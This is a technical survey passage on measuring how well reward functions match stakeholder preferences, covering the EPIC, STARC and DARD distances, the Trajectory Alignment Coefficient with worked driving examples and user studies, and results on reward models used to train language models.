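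Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If every move takes the agent to a random place, all policies do equally well whatever the reward. STARC can give a lower bound because it applies to one environment at a time, but this means it can miss differences that matter elsewhere. Two reward functions that differ only in the reward they give for going through a locked door have a STARC distance of zero, yet an agent moved to a building where the door is open may behave very differently under each. EPIC can detect the difference, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will work in has some reason to prefer it.

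The practical advantage of STARC is smaller than the theory suggests. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and correlated each distance with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. In a larger simulation, where they had to estimate STARC from samples, they compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale that ends at 2. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's exact opposite. These estimates put the three rewards in the right order, but 0.90 alone was not enough to tell that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

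### Training an agent and watching it

Most researchers judge a reward function by training an agent on it and examining what the agent does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This takes a lot of computation because every candidate needs at least one training run. A rough calculation of EPIC for a set of hand-written rewards took them 17 seconds.

A trained agent's score also depends on both how good the reward is and how well the training worked. Wulfe and colleagues trained agents on six reward functions in a task where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, then scored them all with the true reward. Agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6, the lowest of the six, while agents trained on a shaped version of it scored 12.0. Ranking the reward functions by these scores would therefore put the correct one last.

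The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach A will choose it, so the reward will appear correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will choose C, the outcome the user likes least.

How good a learned reward appears can even depend on which agent is evaluated. The two rewards learned from demonstrations in the maze came from an algorithm that trains an agent alongside the reward. Those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

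Researchers who fine-tune language models face the same difficulty. They train a reward model on people's judgments of text and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's output score highly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model's results in this training depend partly on whether it descends from the same base model as the language model, a factor unrelated to how well it represents anyone's preferences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some errors in a reward model are harmless to training and others help it.

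Trained agents are still needed. Gleave et al. and Wulfe et al. both tested their distances by checking whether they predicted the scores of trained agents. A team that has settled on one algorithm and one environment also needs to know how its agent will behave there, which a distance between reward functions doesn't measure.

### Where a true reward comes from

All three distances need a ground-truth reward, so they are mostly limited to benchmarks and theory. Benchmark designers still use EPIC. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it to score predicted rewards, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to test models that derive rewards from images. Skalse and colleagues' counterexamples show that EPIC also captures some differences that don't affect optimal behaviour, contrary to the second paper's description.

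A benchmark's reward may not deserve to be called ground truth either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the rewards supplied with simulated walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Scripted policies earned comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. A candidate reward function at distance zero from such a reward would also reward hopping backwards.

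In theoretical work, researchers can assume that a true reward exists and study how far the reward a method learns may be from it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a STARC distance to study algorithms that infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. They found that a slightly wrong assumption about how people choose actions can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

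Practitioners who already trust one reward function can also use the distances to check whether a revised version is equivalent to it. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods and looking for clusters, because several methods are unlikely to agree by accident. But people share habits such as scoring each moment separately, so rewards learned from their judgments could cluster around the same mistake.

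Most stakeholders cannot supply a true reward function to compare a candidate with. A taxi passenger who could supply one would not need a practitioner to write it, and Muslimani and colleagues give this as the reason EPIC and DARD are of limited use in reward design. The passenger can, however, say which of two drives was better, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward function with such judgments.

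## The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward function and discount factor agree with a stakeholder's comparisons of trajectories. It is 1 if they order every pair as the stakeholder did, and −1 if they reverse every pair. Computing it doesn't require a true reward function or a trained agent.

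### From comparisons to a score

The stakeholder starts by comparing pairs of options. An option can be a single trajectory or a gamble over trajectories, such as a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. For each pair, the stakeholder picks the better option or calls the two equally good. They can leave some pairs out.

The practitioner then calculates the return of each option under the reward function, using the expected return for gambles. This gives the reward function's order for the same pairs. Kendall's tau-b, the version of tau that corrects for ties, measures how well the two sets of answers agree:

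TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- **P** is the number of pairs that both put in the same order.
- **Q** is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders.
- **X₀** is the number of pairs with equal returns that the stakeholder did not call equal.
- **Y₀** is the number of pairs that the stakeholder called equal but whose returns differ.

Pairs that are tied on both sides drop out. Without any ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q) / (P + Q).

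Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with the earlier driving example from Knox's slides. The stakeholder would rather stay parked than take a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash.

| Pair | Stakeholder prefers | Returns | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, parked | Success | 10, 0 | Yes |
| Success, gamble | Success | 10, 4 | Yes |
| Success, crash | Success | 10, −50 | Yes |
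| Parked, gamble | Parked | 0, 4 | No |
| Parked, crash | Parked | 0, −50 | Yes |
| Gamble, crash | Gamble | 4, −50 | Yes |

With P = 5 and Q = 1, the score is about 0.67. Without the gamble, only three pairs would remain, all in the right order, and the score would be a perfect 1.

### How ties change the score

Suppose a simpler reward function gives 10 for arriving and 0 otherwise. A parked car and a crashed car then both have a return of 0, and the gamble has an expected return of 9. This reward function agrees with the stakeholder on four of the six pairs. It puts the gamble and the parked car in the wrong order, and it ties the parked car with the crash. With P = 4, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, the score is 3 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.55. Dividing 3 by all six pairs, without correcting for the tie, would give 0.50.

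The correction favours reward functions that tie some pairs. A reward function that orders four of six pairs correctly and ties the other two scores 4 / √(6 × 4), or about 0.82. One that orders five correctly and one wrongly scores 0.67. Without the correction, both would score 0.67.

A stakeholder who often answers "equally good" lowers the score of almost any reward function, because returns are rarely exactly equal. Suppose the stakeholder calls two of the six pairs equal. A reward function that gets the other four right scores only 0.82 if its returns differ by even a thousandth of a point within each of those two pairs. Treating very small differences in return as ties would reduce this problem, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

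A reward of 0 everywhere ties every pair. The formula then divides zero by zero and gives no score at all.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a study of a racing game, used Kendall's tau-a, which has no tie correction. Each preference label had to favour one of two clips, so the labels contained no ties.

### Why potential-based shaping does not change the score

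A useful score should not change when a designer edits the reward function in a way that makes no difference to the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping is one such edit. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping also leaves the TAC unchanged, provided that the two options in each pair share a starting distribution, meaning the same starting state or the same chances of starting in each state.

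Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After N steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γᴺΦ(s_N) remain. If the trajectory never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the second of these shrinks to zero. The shaped return is therefore

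G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀).

For a gamble, the expected return falls by the average potential of its starting states. Two options with the same starting distribution lose the same amount, so the difference between their returns stays the same. The reward function therefore ranks every pair as before, including ties, so its agreement with the stakeholder's preferences and its score don't change.

The result fails if the two options start in different places. Suppose the stakeholder prefers a taxi trip from the depot, with a return of 8, to one from the airport, with a return of 5. The designer adds shaping based on closeness to the city centre, with a potential of 6 at the depot and 1 at the airport. The returns become 8 − 6 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4, which reverses the order. If this is the only pair, the score drops from 1 to −1, even though the best policy from each place is unchanged. Muslimani and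 colleagues show that for any strict preference between options with different starting distributions, there is a potential that reverses it.

Different pairs can start in different places, as long as both options within a pair start in the same place. For the Hungry Thirsty task, Muslimani and colleagues fixed the agent's starting cell and put the food and water in adjacent corners. This prevented reward shaping from changing the score, but the score covered only one layout and could miss reward functions that fail only when food and water are far apart.

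Multiplying all rewards by a positive number α and adding a constant β to every step also leaves the score unchanged. Each infinite return G becomes αG + β / (1 − γ), so the returns keep their order. Redistribution, however, can change the score. The two reward functions in the earlier traffic-light example can receive different TACs, even though a STARC distance between them would be zero.

### Trajectories that end

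The proofs assume that trajectories go on forever, but people watch trajectories that stop. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens to shaping after a finite number of steps N:

G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

The last term depends on where the trajectory ends, so it can change the order of two trajectories even if they start in the same state. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped returns are 100 + 9 = 109 and 0 + 900 = 900, so the final state with no reward has the higher shaped return. Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the last state in each trajectory to zero.

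Whether the resulting change in the TAC is a mistake depends on why the trajectory stops. If the task ends there, an agent trained on the shaped reward would also choose the worthless state, so the lower score correctly indicates a problem with that reward. If only the recording stops, the agent carries on and the shaping keeps cancelling, so the score changes only because the recording was cut short.

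Hungry Thirsty, for instance, has no natural end, but Muslimani and colleagues stopped each episode after 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, the potential of the last state is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰, which leaves 13% of its value. This matters mostly when trajectories have nearly equal returns. In a 20-step clip, 82% would remain, and without discounting the potential counts in full at any clip length. A practitioner who keeps shaping in a separate term, as Knox recommends, can avoid the problem by scoring only the true reward.

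When trajectories differ in length, adding a constant to the reward for each step can also change the score. In the earlier corridor example, a reward of −1 per step gives the three trajectories returns of −4, −7 and −8, which match the stakeholder's order and score 1. Adding 2 to every step changes the returns to 4, 7 and 8, and the score drops to −1. This drop is also correct, because an agent that earns a point for every step does best by never reaching the goal.

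But the length of a clip cut from a longer activity may be arbitrary. Ma and colleagues compared racing clips of different lengths, so they replaced the return with the average reward per step. This suits a long race that resembles a continuing task. In the corridor, however, all three trajectories would average −1, which would hide the difference in speed that the stakeholder cares about.

### Choosing what to compare

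There are usually far too many possible trajectories to rank, so someone has to choose a sample, and that choice affects the score. The driving reward function from the first example gets four different scores as the list of options changes. The table assumes a stakeholder who would rather stay parked than accept any of these gambles.

| Options compared | Pairs | Disagreements | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
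| Success, parked, crash | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus a 90% chance of success | 6 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus 90% and 50% chances of success | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus 90% and 99% chances of success | 10 | 2 | 0.60 |

A TAC of 0.8 therefore can't serve as a pass mark across tasks, or even across samples. It is safest to compare candidate reward functions on the same pairs, but it isn't always clear whether published comparisons do this. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) scored learned reward functions against the benchmark's own reward on trajectories that came up during training. Their method scored 0.72 on a simulated walking robot, ahead of four others, and 0.60 on a running one, behind three of those four. If each method was scored on trajectories from its own training run, some of the gaps may be due to differences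 between the samples.

The sample also has to be diverse. If a designer samples only competent drives, no crash appears in any pair, so the size of the crash penalty has no effect on the score. Muslimani and colleagues recommend looking for qualitatively different behaviour, for example by partially training agents on different reward functions. Trajectories could also come from human demonstrations or from agents that imitate them.

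The Hungry Thirsty study used episodes from agents partially trained on the task metric. It sorted them into three groups by how many steps the agent was fed: fewer than 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or more. It then drew four episodes at random from each group. The agent was fed for one step in the worst episode and 90 in the best, while the optimal policy averages about 96.

This covers a wide range of skill, but not necessarily a wide range of behaviour. Agents trained on the task metric have no incentive to exploit loopholes in a candidate reward function. Agents trained on the candidate are more likely to produce trajectories that reveal those loopholes, but using them brings back some of the training that the TAC was meant to avoid.

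The same concern applies to much larger samples. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used the TAC to compare candidate reward functions with a known true reward in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Training agents took a lot of computation and finding optimal policies was infeasible, so they scored each candidate on 500 trajectories with a shared starting state. They argue that the TAC measures alignment well when the sample is large and diverse, because it covers all the trajectories, whereas testing trained agents covers only the highest-ranked ones. But their 500 trajectories came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so the sample may lack behaviour that only a faulty reward would encourage.

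### Twelve trajectories against 1,200

A stakeholder can't rank hundreds of trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how many are enough in Hungry Thirsty. They took 54 reward functions, including 31 that people had written in the earlier study of experts, and scored each one on a sample of trajectories, using the task metric in place of a stakeholder's judgment. They used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking of reward functions with the ranking from 1,200 trajectories, and repeated this 50 times for each sample size.

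| Trajectories in the sample | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 | Pairs of reward functions in the same order, ignoring ties | Standard deviation of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 89.8% | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 91.4% | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 96.5% | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 99.0% | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 99.6% | 0.005 |

The percentages are calculated from the correlations. Agreement on about 91% of pairs is good for so little work, since a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs and one of 1,200 contains 719,400. The choice of sample still matters, as the standard deviation shows, and an unlucky set of 12 could give a noticeably worse result. Doubling the sample to about 25 makes the result much more reliable.

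The test doesn't show that 12 trajectories are enough for other tasks. The reward functions in Hungry Thirsty have only four numbers, all the trajectories came from one layout, and the answers came from the task metric, so none were careless. The small and large samples also came from the same kind of agents, so both would lack any behaviour that this sampling method tends to miss. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues needed around 100 preferences before the TAC predicted much about trained agents.

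### Equal scores for unequal mistakes

The TAC counts all disagreements equally. In the following example, a stakeholder ranks four drives from best to worst, and two reward functions each put one pair in the wrong order.

| Drive, from best to worst | Return under reward A | Return under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives on time | 10 | 10 |
| Arrives ten seconds late | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
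| Hits a pedestrian halfway | −1,000 | 5 |
| **TAC** | **0.67** | **0.67** |

Reward A ranks arriving ten seconds late slightly above arriving on time. Reward B ranks hitting a pedestrian above leaving the car parked, the same kind of error that Knox and colleagues found in seven published driving rewards. Each orders five of the six pairs correctly, so their scores are equal. Reward B would even look better if we compared only the top-ranked drives, because it puts arriving on time first. But reward B is dangerous when the car can't drive safely, because it would still rank setting off above staying parked.

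Other rank correlations don't solve this. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that Spearman's rho, a common alternative to Kendall's tau, penalises large differences in rank more heavily. But rewards A and B each swap two neighbouring drives, so Spearman's rho is 0.8 for both. It measures how far each drive moves in the ranking, and here the worst possible mistake moves a drive only one place.

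Comparisons of gambles can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the practitioner adds a fifth option with a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, and the stakeholder ranks it below staying parked. The gamble's expected return is −91 under reward A, which ranks it correctly. Under reward B it is 9.5, well above the return for staying parked. Reward A now misorders one of the ten pairs and scores 0.80, while reward B misorders two and scores 0.60.

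Choices between gambles show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Two people may both rank a crash last, but the one who minds it more will accept less risk of it. If a reward function ordered every possible gamble as the stakeholder does, its returns would also reflect how strong the stakeholder's preferences are. However, the TAC experiments in Hungry Thirsty, Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo used only recorded episodes or clips, so their scores don't measure that strength.

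In their later paper, Muslimani and colleagues introduced Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the score that a learning algorithm can optimise. In the ordinary TAC without ties, each pair contributes +1 or −1. Soft-TAC replaces these with

y × tanh(α × (G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))),

where y is 1 if the stakeholder prefers τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so a pair with nearly equal returns contributes almost nothing. As α grows, every pair's contribution approaches +1 or −1 and Soft-TAC becomes the ordinary TAC.

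With α = 1, Soft-TAC is 0.82 for reward A and 0.52 for reward B, because reward A's mistake involves a difference in return of only 0.1. But the size of this difference depends on the reward function's units, not on anything the stakeholder said. Multiplying all the returns by 100 changes nobody's preferences but brings both scores back to 0.67.

A practitioner can judge reward functions better by reading the list of disagreements as well as the score. The pair "parked car, pedestrian" on that list is enough to show which reward function to reject. The break-even probabilities from the driving audit can then show how much risk a reward function accepts. Finding which part of a reward function caused a disagreement is harder, and Muslimani and colleagues leave it to future work.

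### Missing and circular answers

A perfect score shows agreement only on the pairs that the stakeholder compared. In the Lunar Lander study, the expert judged 148 pairs of clips, and the practitioners saw 15 of them. Many combinations of eight weights could match all 15 judgments and still differ on the other 133.

The choice of pairs affects the score even when the stated answers imply the missing ones. In the first driving example, the stakeholder could give the whole ranking in three answers: success is better than parking, parking is better than the gamble, and the gamble is better than a crash. The other three preferences follow from these. The reward function gets two of the three stated pairs right and one wrong, for a TAC of 0.33. On all six pairs, its TAC is 0.67. The ranking is the same in both cases, so practitioners should fill in the implied pairs either for every candidate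 or for none.

Filling in pairs works only if the answers contain no cycles. Muslimani and colleagues assume there are none, but the formula produces a score either way. Suppose a passenger prefers a fast drive to a smooth one, a smooth drive to a cheap one, and a cheap drive to a fast one. Returns are numbers and can't form a cycle, so no reward function can match more than two of these three answers. The highest possible score is therefore 0.33. A practitioner who sees only the score might spend days adjusting a reward function whose score can't go any higher.

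Asking for a ranked list prevents circular preferences, but it also hides inconsistencies that separate comparisons would reveal. With separate comparisons, the practitioner can check for circular preferences before scoring and work out the highest score that any ranking could reach. Simple mistakes are harder to spot. If a stakeholder gives the wrong answer to one pair in ten, a reward function that matches their real preferences perfectly will score 0.8, the same as one that gets a tenth of the pairs wrong when the stakeholder's answers are all correct.

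## What the coefficient does for designers and what it predicts

Muslimani and colleagues proposed the TAC as an aid for practitioners and tested it with them in two studies. In both, people who saw the score ended up with better reward functions. But each study had only 11 participants, and neither used an outside stakeholder's preferences.

### Choosing between two rewards

The first study used Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water. Muslimani and colleagues showed each participant two reward functions at a time and asked which better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant made four choices with no further help, four with the TAC of both rewards, and four with the TAC and a plot of where the two rankings differed. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better than agents trained on the other, averaged over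 three learning algorithms and many settings.

| | Rewards only | With the TAC | With the TAC and a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload rating (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The improvements in correct choices and workload were statistically significant, but the time saved was not after correction for multiple tests. The times also exclude the work of producing the expert's ranking, which is needed to compute the score.

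Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing, while three got every choice right. Those three may have noticed that they could choose correctly by comparing only the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which encourages an agent to stay at the water. In all 12 pairs listed in the paper, the better reward function sets this value lower.

The two rewards in each pair also usually differed widely in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward stayed fed for fewer than two steps out of 200, while agents trained on the better one stayed fed for about 30 to 52. The study shows that the score helps people avoid a broken reward, but hardly tests whether the score helps them choose between two rewards that both work.

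A participant could also do well by always picking the higher score, without understanding either reward. Eight of the 11 participants liked the version with the plot best, and two liked the score without a plot least because it gave too little detail.

### Tuning eight weights

In the second, harder study, Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners with a master's degree or PhD to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander so that the reward agreed with an expert's choices between clips. Six participants saw the TAC after every change and five did not. Both groups saw the returns of both clips in all 15 pairs, so the five without the TAC could have counted the agreements themselves.

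The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and recorded 125 landing attempts. An attempt succeeded if at least one leg touched down on the target pad.

| Group | TAC | Landing success | Adjustments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Without score | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| With score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Without score | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| With score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
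| Without score | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Without score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| With score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

Average landing success was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it (p = 0.042). Participants with the score also reported about 30% less workload. They still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

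The difference in landing success is large but uncertain. Only one person in the group without the score had any success, and the test was one-sided, meaning that it could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The group with the score also rated the experience of designing rewards slightly higher, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.0. That difference was not significant, but a comparison of six people with five could easily miss a real one.

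The table also shows how well the TAC predicts a trained agent's success. Over all 11 rewards, Kendall's tau between the score and landing success is 0.51. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the four lowest-scoring rewards, whose agents failed completely. Among the seven rewards that scored 0.62 or more, the higher-scoring reward trained the better agent in 10 pairs and the worse agent in 9.

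The reward function supplied with Lunar Lander scored only 0.62, yet its agents landed on the pad every time. When Muslimani and colleagues had an algorithm fit the weights to the expert's choices, the resulting rewards scored between 0.80 and 0.88, but their agents landed on the pad 50% or 70% of the time on average, depending on the fitting method.

The mismatch may arise partly because the TAC and landing success measure different things. The expert also compared pairs of failed landings, and preferred a quick crash to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. A reward that gets such pairs wrong scores lower on the TAC but may still train an agent that always lands. Landing success doesn't account for fuel or speed, which the expert cared about.

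Another part comes from how hard a reward is to learn from. One participant gave 1,000 for a safe landing and 0 for everything else. This sparse reward scored 0.73, but agents trained on it reached the pad only 17% of the time.

### Who stood in for the stakeholder

In the first study, the researchers used the task metric both to produce the "expert" ranking and to judge which reward trained better agents. The ranking therefore contained no mistakes or personal taste, and it matched the test of success exactly.

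In the second study, the expert was one of the paper's authors, who judged 148 pairs from the video clips without seeing rewards or other numbers. These were human judgments and could contain errors. But unlike a typical passenger or patient, the author knew the task and how the preferences would be used.

Both studies therefore tested whether a practitioner can match a reward to preferences that someone else has supplied in usable form. They leave open whether an outside stakeholder would rank the same clips the same way twice, or whether the ranking would capture what that person wants. If the ranking doesn't capture that, a practitioner who follows the score will fit the reward to the wrong target, as Muslimani and colleagues warn in their first paper.

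### Discarding rewards before training

TAC can be computed without training an agent, so it could save a lot of computation when a language model writes the reward functions. Ma and colleagues tried this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where fully training one agent takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions. The system kept the five with the highest TAC and trained an agent on each for a fifth of the full training time.

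A vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, then compared the five agents in pairs. Its ten judgments determined the round's winner and were added to the data for calculating the TAC in the next round. The model's judgments matched those of human players on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the players agreed with each other (79%).

After four rounds, three of ten runs had produced an agent that beat GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. A simpler system that wrote and trained one reward per round did so in one of ten runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the TAC, because the simpler system lacked both the TAC and a set of trained agents to choose from.

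Ma and colleagues doubt that the filter helped much. They pooled all 400 judgments from the ten runs, calculated the TAC from random subsets of different sizes, and checked whether the reward with the higher TAC had trained the preferred agent. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only with about 100 judgments or more. In the actual runs, the filter had no judgments to use in the first round and only 30 by the fourth.

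Even the threshold of 100 may be optimistic, because the score was calculated from judgments among the same 400 it was used to predict. An agent tends to earn more under its own reward than a rival does, so a comparison in which the model preferred that agent raises the score of the agent's reward and probably lowers the score of the rival's. A designer screening a newly written reward has no such comparison.

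### How many comparisons a score needs

Some simple arithmetic shows why ten judgments are too few. Suppose a reward function agrees with the stakeholder on 80% of all possible pairs. Without ties, its true TAC is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The score from a random sample of n independent pairs will vary around 0.6 with a standard error of

2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

Suppose a second reward agrees on only 70% of pairs, for a true TAC of 0.4, and its errors are independent of the first reward's. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that the better reward scores higher when both are evaluated on the same sample, with ties broken at random.

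| Independent pairs | Standard error of the 0.6 score | Chance of picking the better reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 30 | 0.15 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 95% |
| 400 | 0.04 | Over 99% |

With ten pairs, choosing between these two rewards by score gives the worse one about 30% of the time. The Lunar Lander study used 15 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.21. A participant who raised the score from 0.60 to 0.73 gained agreement on only one more pair, which could easily be luck.

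Real samples usually carry less information than the table suggests, because their pairs are not independent. The ten judgments in each Gran Turismo round all involved the same five agents, so an unusual race by one agent could affect four judgments. The 66 pairs from the ranking of 12 trajectories in Hungry Thirsty also carry less information than 66 independent pairs. A practitioner can learn more by asking about 66 pairs of different clips, but the stakeholder would have to watch up to 132 clips.

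### Why a high score can go with a poor policy

More comparisons reduce the chance error in the score, but they don't fix a sample that lacks the behaviour the agent will learn. Suppose one drive in 10,000 exploits a loophole in the reward. A random sample of 100 drives has a 99% chance of missing it, and the reward could order all 4,950 pairs in that sample correctly. A well-trained agent could still find the loophole and use it on every drive, because training searches for whatever earns the most reward. In the earlier maze experiment, the Mirage reward likewise looked nearly perfect on random movements, but agents trained on it failed.

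*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the same two sources of error for language models. It proves a bound on the error with one term for sampling, which shrinks as the sample grows, and another for reward shift. The reward-shift term is the reward model's error on its training data multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy, so collecting more of the same data doesn't remove this term.

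A reward can also order the sampled trajectories well and still give the agent the wrong balance of incentives. In another Gran Turismo experiment, Muslimani and colleagues had two methods learn how much weight to put on progress along the track, with every other weight fixed. They used 1,429 pairs of drives, always preferring the faster lap. The learned rewards had almost identical scores:

| Fitting method | Average weight on progress | TAC | Average lap time | Unfinished laps |
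|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | About 7 | 0.97 | 270.7 seconds | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy, the standard method | About 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 seconds | 11 |

A gap of 0.005 in the score is only a few pairs. But multiplying the weight on progress by 14 makes speed far more important relative to the rest of the reward, and the agents drove very differently.

A low score can mislead too. In the same game, the researchers learned weights for a timid driving style from 118 pairs of races. All 12 resulting rewards had a TAC between −0.32 and −0.24, so they put nearly two-thirds of the pairs in the wrong order. Agents trained on the rewards learned with Soft-TAC still drove timidly. They averaged 1.0 collisions and 1.3 overtaking attempts, compared with 4.4 and 2.7 under the default reward.

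The fixed part of the reward probably explains this. Only the weights for collisions and overtaking could change, and the reward still included a term for progress along the track. If the timid drivers in the recordings were slower, they would get less total reward even with a heavy collision penalty. A new agent trained with that penalty could still learn to keep its distance.

### Ranking accuracy and policy quality in language models

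Most research on how well agreement predicts the trained policy concerns language models. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the preferred order. Without ties, the TAC is twice the accuracy, minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a TAC of 0.6.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preference labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as candidates. They measured each candidate's accuracy and how much of the possible improvement in true reward a language model gained by optimising that candidate.

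They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. PPO retrains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and Kendall's tau was 0.66 and 0.47. The more accurate of two candidates therefore led to the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Candidates of similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

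Best-of-n only chooses among answers the model already gives, while PPO can train the model to give answers it rarely or never gave before. If the problem lies in behaviour outside the sample, we would expect the weaker correlation seen for PPO.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a reward model's errors were pure chance. Suppose its score for each answer is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with standard deviations σ and s. Then

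accuracy = 1 − arctan(s / σ) / π,

and the share of an apparent gain in reward that is real is σ² / (σ² + s²).

| Accuracy | Equivalent TAC | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 35% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 90% |

At 80% accuracy, an answer that the reward model scores 10 points above average is, on average, truly about 6.5 points better. If this ratio held at every score, picking higher-scoring answers would always help, and accuracy alone would determine how much. The experiments did not consistently fit this pattern. Performance hardly fell under stronger optimisation when one model served as the true reward, but with another it fell for nearly all candidates, including some of similar accuracy. Accuracy measures how often the reward model is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the answers that optimisation favours.

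Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every pair of answers correctly and training with it can still be arbitrarily slow. This happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, because scores with such low variance give the learning algorithm little information about which answers to favour. The proven lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times longer.

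Razin and colleagues tested this with five trained reward models and an artificial one that ranked all answers perfectly but gave them similar scores. Training with the artificial model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the six models, score variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training data, while accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. Averaging variance with accuracy on both these and other answers gave the highest correlation, 0.94.

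The negative correlation for accuracy depends on including the artificial model, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that less accurate models are more prone to exploitation in longer training. Like accuracy, the TAC depends only on order, so it shares the weakness they identified. A reward that gives 1.000 for a good drive and 0.999 for a poor one gets the same TAC as one that gives 1 and 0.

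Other studies found weak links between accuracy and results, particularly when researchers measured accuracy on different material from the training task. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on a general benchmark correlated negatively with improvement, while accuracy on examples from the training set predicted it much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of personal preferences. The best had Spearman correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

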